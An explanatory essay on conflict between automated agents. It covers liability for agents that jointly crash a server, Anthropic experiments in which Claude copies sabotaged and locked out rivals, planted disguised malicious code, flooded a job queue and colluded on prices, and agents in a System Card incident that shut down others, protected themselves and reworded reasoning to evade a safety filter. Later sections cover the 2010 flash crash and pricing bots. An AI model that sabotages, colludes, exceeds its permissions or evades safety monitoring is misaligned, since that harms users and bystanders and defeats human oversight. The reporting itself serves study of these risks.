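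### One loss, two companies

Suppose two travel companies run agents that look for cheap rooms on a shared booking server. The server can handle 100 requests a second, and each agent sends 60. Either agent alone would be harmless, but together they crash the server. A small hotel that has no agent loses $10,000 in bookings.

To establish cause, a court would normally ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's act. Here the answer is no for both companies, so each is a cause. If a third company's agent sent another 60 requests, this test would fail, because removing any one agent would still leave 120 requests and the server would still crash. Each company could then say that its own agent made no difference. Courts can handle such cases in other ways, such as by asking whether each act contributed substantially to the harm.

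The hotel may also be unable to show which agents were involved. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who was hit in the eye and couldn't tell who had shot him. The court held both hunters responsible unless one could prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury. The hotel has a weaker case if, unlike the injured man, it can't name the companies or show that they did anything wrong.

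Suppose a limiter that prevented the overload would have cost either company $6,000. If the crash was certain, leaving the limiter out was careless by Hand's formula, because $6,000 is less than the $10,000 loss. But neither company knew about the other's agent. If a reasonable company would have put the chance of such a collision at 10%, the expected loss was $1,000, so neither company was careless and the hotel can't recover damages for negligence. After a few well-known crashes, the same omission would look careless, so the law may protect later victims better than the first ones.

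Product liability may not help the hotel either. Sixty requests a second is a reasonable rate for a server built to handle 100, so the agent's design may not be defective, and its maker could describe the other agent as an outside cause. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that can be expected to be used with it, but a rival's agent might not count as such a product. The directive also compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not businesses for lost sales.

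Some contests may not break any rule. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect of a system, from unlawful and criminal behaviour. Two agents that distort prices together without clearly breaking the law are deviant. Campedelli also warns that interacting agents can produce behaviour that no one programmed and that is hard to detect or explain, which makes cause and fault harder to prove.

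### Better records and shared liability

Better records would help with proof. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain linking the data an agent used to its inference, decision, action and the effects. Each handoff between agents gets its own entry. This suits agents that pass work to one another, such as a research agent that briefs a purchasing agent, but the travel companies' agents never do. Each company's record would show a normal search followed by a server error, and the hotel would need both records, with matching times, to reconstruct the crash. The server's own log might be more useful to the hotel than either agent's record.

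Somebody must also connect the agents to their owners. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule that would require every agent that enters a contract or transaction to be registered to an identified person or company, who would be legally accountable for everything the agent does. The hotel could then identify the travel companies and, if the law compensated its kind of loss, make them pay without proving carelessness. Hadfield and Koh point out that the rule would go well beyond most present law.

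They also consider making agents legal persons, as companies are. The hotel could then sue the agents themselves, but only if the agents held assets that a court could seize. An agent with only $2,000 couldn't pay a $10,000 claim, and owners would be tempted to give their agents as little as possible.

A public record of each agent's past conduct could discourage harm without lawsuits, because people could refuse to deal with agents that had caused trouble. Hadfield and Koh warn that long records may drive everyone towards the few agents with good histories, and that agents might erase or falsify theirs. In one model they cite, when participants can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among those who stay for a long time but sometimes survives among those who stay for a moderate time.

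When two companies are liable for the same loss, some legal systems let the victim collect all of it from either one, which can then recover a share from the other. This protects the hotel if one company is bankrupt or abroad. It doesn't settle how much each company finally pays, and that split affects whether the crash happens again.

Suppose everyone now expects the crash and the two companies will split the $10,000 equally. Each would pay $5,000, less than the $6,000 cost of a limiter, so neither buys one, even though a single limiter would save $4,000 overall. With ten companies and equal shares, each would pay only $1,000 and have even less reason to buy one. If each of the two companies instead had to pay the full $10,000, one to the hotel and the other as a fine, either would buy a limiter if it expected the other not to.

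The companies could also solve the problem by bargaining. They could buy one limiter together for $3,000 each, less than the $5,000 each they would otherwise pay the hotel. The hotel wouldn't need an agent in that negotiation, because liability would already make the companies pay for its loss. But the companies would have no reason to make the deal if the hotel couldn't identify them, couldn't afford to sue, or had no right to compensation for lost bookings.

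## Do AI agents fight when nobody tells them to?

The travel companies' agents overloaded the booking server by accident, without targeting each other. Language-model agents sometimes do target each other. In the server test that Anthropic published in August 2026, nobody told the agents to attack anything or warned them about rivals, yet every model tested began to sabotage the other agents' work.

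### Three copies on one server

Each run used three copies of one version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and all three had administrator rights on a fourth machine that held a Python program. One copy had to translate the program into Rust, another into Go and the third into TypeScript, so at most one could finish with its translation in place. Anthropic ran each model 120 times, for up to four hours each.

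The copies soon treated their setbacks as deliberate obstruction. They protected their own versions and removed the others', and some then planted disguised malicious code. This is escalation, in which each agent responds to the other's move with a stronger one.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- **Force:** one copy locks the others out of the server.
- **Passivity:** all but one copy stop taking part.
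- **Truce:** all the copies agree to a settlement.
- **No settlement:** the conflict is still going on when the time runs out.

About 118 of 120 runs (98%) with Mythos 5, one of the newer models in the test, ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. Those two figures don't appear in Anthropic's own text.

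The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one copy locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic counts these runs as truces. In most runs with the newer models, the copies settled within two hours, but they could still have sabotaged each other for an hour or more before apologizing.

The bystanders on a working server would be the people who use the program. One Mythos Preview copy wrote that locking the others out might harm real colleagues, but it weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the live service unusable, and treated that damage as a reason to use force. The server had no real customers, and Anthropic measured how each conflict ended, not how long the program was down, so the harm to bystanders is a reasonable inference.

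A truce can also fail the people who sent the agents. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to test the speed of all three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust copy reasoned that Rust would probably win and that it should avoid seeming to have picked measurements that suited it. The Go and TypeScript copies accepted the result and abandoned their assignments. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, notes that two of the three users got nothing they had asked for. Those users are participants in the conflict. The program's customers are the bystanders, and they might be perfectly happy with the deal, since the server would work again.

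### A flooded queue and matching prices

Agents in Anthropic's job-queue test needed no administrator rights. They had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Ten such programs running continuously would send that many requests in a little over two hours.

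The bystander would be someone who submits a single job by hand. If the system chose among requests at random, that person's chance of being chosen would be about one in 20,500. But no such person took part in the test, and Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs would have gone through without the flood. Some of the rejected jobs might have failed anyway because the system was small. The figures also come from a single run. Still, the mechanism is easy to believe, since ordinary internet traffic needs congestion control, rules that slow senders down when a network fills up.

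The pricing game was a form of Bertrand competition, in which three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. If buyers always choose the cheapest seller, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, until the price is close to 10. The agents with a private channel avoided this by agreeing on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

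Anthropic calls both results collusion. The explicit agreement clearly is, but matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers in perfect competition would also all charge the same price, which here would be 10. Buyers lose only what they pay above that, so a price of 14 would cost them an extra 4 per unit. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, so the buyers' loss is also an inference.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time, which makes a flood more likely. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name. In another, agents repeatedly faced a dilemma like that of the two ticket-buying agents, and they all used the same strategy and betrayed one another in the same round. Herding is a similar concern in trading simulations. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories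 and won't all be Claude.

### Agents with a common goal

Anthropic described no sabotage among agents that it gave a common goal. In one test, 45 agents shared a forum while they searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, but the agents sharing a forum also processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the code that both groups searched, they found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text processed.

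In another test, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. Older models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, then abandoned most of them. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. The games were bad, but the agents' failures looked like poor teamwork. So agents don't seem to fight just because other agents are present.

Two more of Anthropic's experiments help explain why a fight is hard to stop. To end the conflict on the server, each copy had to reveal its orders, which only it knew, and the others had to believe it. In one experiment, groups of four agents had to make a decision together. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models only 17% to 36%. A single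 agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

In the other experiment, an agent received reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and had to use contradictions between the reports to work out which ones to ignore. Newer models did better. These results fit the high rate of truces with Mythos 5, but Anthropic didn't test whether the same abilities produced the truces.

### One agent for each user

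Most people's wishes conflict less completely than an order to use Rust and an order to use Go. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied milder conflicts, in which users competed for something but could reach a sensible compromise. They tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement of agents. In one arrangement, a single agent served every user. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another.

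In the four kinds of scenario, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and friends shared a food order or a booking. For the first two, the score is the value of the work completed, as a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, it is the percentage of urgent cases the agents handled successfully.

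| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

Separate agents did worse in every row, but often without anything that looks like a fight. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As the number of users rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

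Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgments against a human's. Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, so interfering with one user's job may help the group.

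The researchers whose jobs disappeared had agents of their own, so they were participants, not bystanders. The clinic case comes closer to harming bystanders. The clinic's calendar was full, so an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving another patient's routine appointment. The patient who lost the slot had not called the clinic that morning and had no agent there. Paliskara and colleagues counted a case as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

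This makes the clinic the closest these studies come to measuring harm to bystanders, although the patients were simulated and the score combines both groups. Even a success changes the routine patient's appointment. That happens because the calendar is full, and it would also happen if a single agent served everyone.

Much of the trouble at the clinic came from scattered information. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, teams using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 56.9% of cases, compared with 92.6% for a single agent. When each caller gave all the facts at once, teams succeeded in 92.8% of cases and a single agent in 96.8%. Sending messages didn't always help. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could use only the shared patient notes and calendar, but in 69.5% when they could also send messages.

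Three instructions fixed most of this. Agents had to give urgent patients a same-day appointment instead of an alternative, act on information from another caller (such as a relative), and book the appointment before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, higher than a single agent achieved without those instructions.

The group orders had a similar problem. In each scenario, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But the message reached that agent's working text in time in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases, preventing the agent from placing the order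 until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, this fixed 73.1% of the cases, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without the change.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

A live trial in February 2026 gave agents more freedom. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with email accounts, long-term memory and their own machines. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

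In the first case, a woman asked an agent she didn't own to keep a made-up password secret, then pressed it to delete the email about the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she confirmed twice that it should go ahead, it reset its email account and lost access to its mail. The harm was documented, but it fell on the agent's owner, and a person caused it rather than a rival agent.

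Some of the other failures could hurt outsiders. Shapira and colleagues list agents that passed libellous claims to one another, which would harm the people the claims were about. Another agent kept replying to emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The recipients were outsiders, but the agent wasn't competing with anyone, and its operators fixed the problem by limiting it to unread messages.

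The trial is weak evidence about spontaneous fighting. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the tools that would have let them act alone, even when told to be autonomous. Shapira and colleagues wanted to learn which failures were possible, so they didn't estimate how often each happens. They also gave strangers direct access to the agents, against the software's security advice.

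### Faulty agents or a faulty set-up

*The Agents Called a Truce* attributes the server conflict mostly to the set-up. Anthropic's researchers chose three contradictory tasks and gave the agents administrator rights, a combination described in the commentary as rare in normal use. A program with real control over the work could have chosen one language before any copy started. Simulated war games raise the same doubt, because their designers also decide what the agents will fight over.

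The set-up can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 settled their conflicts differently even though every model had the same tasks and permissions. The copies could also have asked who else was working on the server before they attacked. A human engineer whose work kept disappearing would probably have asked sooner. The copies had no dedicated channel for asking, but they could leave notes in shared files, which is how many of them eventually made peace.

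Training can make agents more aggressive too. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, describes how Claude lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Refusing a refund hurts a customer who has no part in the rivalry, so changing only the agent would have protected a bystander in this case.

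An incident on Anthropic's computers supports both explanations. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes agents that were solving mathematics problems when some of them accidentally started up in the same folder. They shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many shut down other agents and took steps to protect themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them, so they changed their wording to get past it.

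Nobody had given these agents contradictory orders, so agents can fight without a researcher setting up the conflict. Anthropic blames a "slightly broken scaffold" (the software that launched the agents), and separate folders would probably have prevented the incident. But the agents also misread what was happening and responded with force, the same mistake the copies on the server made.

Running the server test in four versions would help separate the two causes. The copies could have administrator or ordinary rights, and Anthropic could either tell them about the other copies or leave them to find out. If a single sentence about the other copies prevented nearly all the sabotage, better instructions would be an easy fix. If informed copies with ordinary rights still sabotaged one another, the models would be the main cause. Anthropic reports no such comparison. *Worse Together* varied the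 set-up but kept the models the same, and its results suggest that small changes can make a large difference, at least in mild conflicts.

A better set-up is easiest to arrange inside one company, where a manager can assign separate tasks and restrict permissions. Contradictory orders are normal between companies. Two people may want the same restaurant table, and nobody is in charge of both their assistants. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that a team leader won't always be available in systems that arise on their own. Strangers' agents will seldom have administrator rights on the same server, but they can send it too many requests. The flooded queue is therefore probably a better guide than the lockouts to what they would do to a public service.

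### Counting fights outside the laboratory

Anthropic found the fight over the shared folder by automatically monitoring most of its internal traffic, and found no other such incident. The *System Card* describes such fights as rarer than other misconduct that appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. That doesn't establish how readily agents fight when they meet, because fights could be this rare even if agents always fought their rivals but seldom met one.

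Better evidence would start with a count of encounters, meaning occasions when agents with different owners or instructions tried to use the same file, account or queue. If investigators found no fights in 3,000 independent encounters, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one fight per 1,000 encounters. On a service with a million encounters a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 1,000 fights a day.

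The best-known recent incidents don't fill this gap. Anderson points out that they mostly involved agents cooperating when they weren't supposed to, as when OpenAI agents left one another messages while breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. Fights may be less common than this kind of cooperation, or harder to notice. Two agents that keep undoing each other's work may look like an ordinary outage, whereas a break-in at another company attracts investigators.

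Investigators would need each agent's instructions, permissions and a record of its actions to find out who or what was at fault. To find out whether bystanders suffered, they would also need to know how long the service was down and how many outsiders' orders failed. A company with many servers could also run an experiment by picking half of the servers at random and giving the agents there separate workspaces and fewer permissions. If outages caused by fighting almost disappeared on those servers, the set-up would be the main cause. If they continued at nearly the same rate, the company would have to change the agents.

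## What causes flash crashes among trading algorithms?

Exchanges record every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a conflict between trading programs in more detail than they can most conflicts between agents on a company's server. The best-studied case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and then recovered within about half an hour.

### How one sale can move a price

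An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the order book for a stock contains offers to buy 100 shares at $40, 100 at $39 and 100 at $30. Someone who sells 250 shares at once gets $40 a share for the first 100, $39 for the next 100 and $30 for the last 50. The price has fallen by a quarter, although nothing about the company has changed.

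A market is liquid when it has enough orders for people to trade without moving the price very far. Much of the liquidity comes from firms that buy from anyone who wants to sell, then resell soon afterwards. These firms can usually withdraw their orders at any time.

Many small investors use stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a chosen level. FA Magazine's *Herds and Bubbles* gives the example of a $40 share with a stop-loss order at $30. If the price drops straight from $40 to $20, the order sells at $20, because it guarantees a sale but not a price. That sale pushes the price down further and can trigger other people's stop-loss orders.

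### The afternoon of 6 May

Prices were already falling on May 6, 2010 because of worries about Greek government debt. The fullest official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it already owned. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

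This rule can create a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If other traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, it tries to sell 1,800, even though nobody new wants to buy. Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 contracts changed hands each minute. At that pace, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to finish selling. On 6 May it sold 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, about five times as fast.

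High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within milliseconds, bought some of these contracts and soon began reselling them. The E-mini's price fell 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. In the 15 seconds before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators compared this trading to a game of hot potato. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price fell another 1.7% in those seconds and that offers to buy shrank to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

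Many individual shares kept falling. Some traders had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, which spread the selling from one market to the other. SEC chair Schapiro (2010) explained in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that many firms had also programmed their software to stop trading if a major index moved abnormally. Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders from their own holdings sent most of those orders to the public exchanges, where few buyers remained. Some shares sold for a penny because the only offers to buy were placeholders that firms never expected anyone to accept.

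Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini had regained nearly all its loss, and most shares were back to normal prices.

### Who lost money

The clearest bystanders were individual investors with stop-loss orders. Schapiro reported an estimate that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of their orders in half an hour. In Schapiro's hypothetical illustration, if all of these orders had sold at 10% below the day's closing price, the investors would have lost more than $200 million compared with that price. People sometimes mistake this figure for a measured loss.

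The exchanges cancelled trades that were more than 60% away from the 2:40 price but let many other bad trades stand, so some people who sold at slightly better prices ended up worse off than those who sold at the worst prices. For a share worth $40 at 2:40, the cut-off was $16. Someone whose order sold at $15 got the share back, while someone whose order sold at $17 was left with $23 less than the 2:40 price.

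Some investors also lost money that the recovery couldn't restore. Listeners told the American radio programme Marketplace (2011) that their stop-loss sales had left them with huge tax bills. Someone who had bought a share years earlier for $10 and sold it for $30 that afternoon could owe tax on the $20 gain, even if they bought the share back the same day.

Most of the trading losses were transfers, since whoever bought at $17 could soon resell at close to $40. A lasting loss of trust might be a net loss to society. Money flowed out of American share funds every week between the crash and Schapiro's speech in September, though she acknowledged there could be several reasons.

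### The fund's program

Waddell & Reed's sale of E-mini futures is the simplest explanation for the 2010 flash crash, but the size of the sale alone may not explain it. The sale caused the year's largest single-day net change in any trader's E-mini position. Within the previous year, the company had sold as many contracts without a crash, but over more than five hours and using a mixture of manual and automated trading that took price into account.

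But many professionals at a conference described in WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* doubted that one 75,000-contract order could have caused everything that happened that day. The recovery is the best evidence for their view. According to the regulators' report, the program executing the order kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose rapidly. It sold its first 35,000 contracts in a falling market and most or all of the other 40,000 in a rising one. Its instructions did not change, so the market's change in direction must have come largely from other traders.

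### The fast traders

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. These were the busiest of the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little at any time.

Those 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Slower traders who also kept their holdings low, whom the study calls market makers, never held more than 1,500. Neither group was willing to take on anything close to 75,000 contracts on any day in the study. Long-term investors would have had to buy most of them, and they needed either more time or a much lower price.

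The fast traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell in the seconds when it fell. This pattern did not change during the crash, although the market makers' pattern did, which is evidence that the fast traders did not suddenly panic or malfunction. Their usual behaviour could still do harm, because selling into a falling price does little damage when there are plenty of buyers and a lot when there are almost none. Just before the trading pause, the price fell sharply as the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts. In a 2014 version of the paper, the researchers concluded that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of everyone else.

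In this part of the crash, the fund's program and the fast traders were competing to sell to the same few buyers. Each fast trader would have wanted someone else to be holding the contracts if the price fell further, but passing them around did not attract a long-term buyer.

The study covers only the futures market, but most of the extreme prices were in individual shares. It also includes only completed trades, so it can't show the effect of cancelled orders.

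### The spoofer

Navinder Sarao, a British trader, used spoofing, which means placing orders that one plans to cancel. He did this so that other traders would see what looked like heavy selling and lower their own prices. On 6 May his software placed about $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market and changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them. American prosecutors charged him with 22 crimes in 2015, and he later pleaded guilty to two. The CFTC concluded that he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

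Sarao probably made the market weaker, but his spoofing does not explain the whole crash well. He had used similar methods on other days without causing a crash. According to the prosecutors' own timeline, he switched the software off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. A fake order can mislead other programs only while it is in the order book, although the trades it has already provoked may continue to affect those programs.

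### The missing buyers

These three explanations are weakest on the collapse of individual shares. Waddell & Reed's program and Sarao's software both traded E-minis, and the E-mini was already recovering while many shares were still falling. The withdrawal of buyers better explains why those shares kept falling. A stop-loss order triggered at $36 does limited harm if somebody is bidding $35, but the shares can sell for almost nothing if every serious buyer has left.

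Each firm had sensible reasons to stop trading. Prices looked wrong, its data might have been faulty, and the exchanges might later cancel some of its trades but not others. If only one firm had withdrawn, its rivals would have filled the gap. But many firms responded to the same fall by withdrawing at the same time, a form of herding that can happen even when firms share no software, and this left small investors with nobody to sell to.

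These explanations are compatible. Worries about Greece and Sarao's orders probably weakened the market, the fund's program added heavy selling, and the fast traders' race to resell made the E-mini fall more steeply. Buyers then withdrew, which turned a 5% fall in the index into a fall of more than 60% for some shares. There is less evidence about how much each factor contributed, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of the participants.

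Automated trading may not have made such events more common. Gao and Mizrach, who studied American shares from 1993 to 2011, found breakdowns in market quality in every year. Apart from during the financial crisis, breakdowns became rarer in the later years, and 2010 did not have an unusual number.

### One firm's faulty software

The trading firm Knight Capital had a much simpler accident on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight no longer used. The new software reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so the eighth server began sending orders without tracking how many had already gone through.

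In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. Its engineers made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, causing those servers to run the old function too.

The SEC found that Knight Capital's trading contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, so some outsiders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. But Knight itself bore most of the loss. The accident did not depend on a rival agent, and correctly updating one server would have prevented it.

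The software at the centre of the flash crash did roughly what its owners had set it to do. Waddell & Reed's program sold 75,000 contracts at the rate it was supposed to, though the firm was careless not to give it a price limit. The firms that stopped trading had also chosen that response in advance. This supports the argument that agents can each serve their owners and still hurt bystanders together. But critics can reply that Waddell & Reed surely didn't want to sell at the bottom of a crash, and that a better agent might have slowed down when the buyers disappeared.

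### What AI traders might change

Newer AI traders could learn their own strategies instead of following written rules. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about this for several years. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he discussed "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems that human traders may not fully understand. He worried that they might worsen market volatility or collude in ways that are hard to detect. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, but he named herding as a possible future risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

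Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The loss of liquidity is the closest of these to what hurt small investors in 2010. The committee's own assessment that month also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

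Trading agents that behave alike are more likely to withdraw from a market all at once. Suppose 20 firms supply most of the offers to buy a share, and during a sudden fall each has a 10% chance of withdrawing. On average two withdraw, whether or not the firms decide independently. If they do, the chance that at least half withdraw is about 7 in a million. If they all run the same model on the same data and always make the same choice, there is a 10% chance that all 20 withdraw together. Someone who tested each firm's agent separately would see the same 10% in both cases.

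Real firms would fall somewhere between these extremes, but it isn't clear where. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is trying to find out through simulations that focus on herding. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, is also concerned about agents reacting alike.

Agents could also profit from other people's herding. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Wharton finance professors Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Someone with a stop-loss order sells this way when the price falls far enough. Suppose a share trades at $31 and many people have stop-loss orders at $30. Speculators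 could sell borrowed shares until the price reaches $30 and triggers those orders, then buy the shares back at a profit when the price drops to $27.

Such coordination may not require the agents to communicate. In an earlier paper with Yan Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou and Goldstein simulated trading programs that learned by trial and error. Without any agreement or messages, the programs learned to hold back from competing with one another and made larger profits than competition would have allowed. These results come from simulated markets, whose designers choose how the other investors behave, so they show that the danger is possible but not how often it occurs in real trading.

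People in finance disagree about how soon such agents will matter. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that human traders think they are far off, because agents could go rogue and personal relationships are valuable. These traders know the work well but have a personal interest in the answer. Ang (2026) reports in *Who's trading your crypto?* that Alex Svanevik, who runs the cryptocurrency data company Nansen, expects trading through agents to be normal by 2028. Both predictions could be right if agents take over cryptocurrency trading before other markets.

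Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* cites a survey which found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, but many of its current uses are in lower-risk areas. An agent that summarises documents cannot start a flash crash, so it would be more useful to know what share of trades agents make without human approval, and how many of those agents run on the same few models.

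### Rivalry, herding or a fault

Herding best explains why people lost money on 6 May, because the fall in the E-mini would have hurt them much less if enough buyers had stayed in the market for individual shares. Rivalry made the E-mini's fall steeper. Faulty software explains Knight's losses far better than it explains the flash crash.

Rivalry may also cause some of the herding. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs that fast traders profit by accepting slower traders' offers before those traders can update them. Someone who offers to buy at $40 just as the price drops to $39 loses $1 a share to whoever sells to them first. Leaving an offer open is riskier when prices move faster, so a slower firm may withdraw mainly to avoid losing money to faster rivals. In that case, requiring firms to use different models wouldn't by itself bring the buyers back.

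To tell these causes apart, investigators would need a record of every order, including cancelled ones, with the owner's identity and accurate times across both shares and futures. In 2010 Schapiro was promoting the SEC's consolidated audit trail, but the SEC designed it to cover orders for shares and options, not futures such as the E-mini. Investigators would also need each firm's rules for withdrawing from the market or, if the firm used an AI agent, the agent's model, data and instructions.

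Investigators could then compare moments when prices fell equally fast but different numbers of fast traders were active. If slower firms withdrew much sooner when more fast traders were present, rivalry would be an important cause. If they withdrew at the same index level regardless of who else was trading, a shared signal would be the better explanation. To test for a suspected fault, investigators could check whether one firm's orders departed from what its owner had specified, then simulate the day without those orders. The simulation would have to estimate how everyone else would have reacted, so it would give a firmer answer for Knight, whose orders made up much of the trading in some shares, than for 6 May.

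## Who pays for bidding wars and races for speed?

In April 2011, an Amazon seller was asking $23,698,655.93 for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen traced the price to two sellers whose software was reacting to each other's prices.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so they doubled about every three days.

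Eisen's figures are consistent. When a researcher in his laboratory first noticed the listings, the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91. Applying the two rules to that price for two more rounds gives a bordeebook price of $3,536,674, within $2 of the $3,536,675.57 Eisen saw at the end of the next day.

Neither rule was absurd by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a margin. But prices climb without limit whenever the two multipliers multiply to more than 1. If bordeebook had added only 0.1%, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have slowly fallen.

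No one seems to have suffered much. Buyers could choose from 15 used copies starting at $35.54, and Eisen mentions no sale at the inflated prices. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Someone who insisted on a new copy may have had to wait, and the sellers probably lost some business. The same two pricing rules could do more harm to people who urgently needed something that nobody else sold.

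### Bidding for a place on Ethereum

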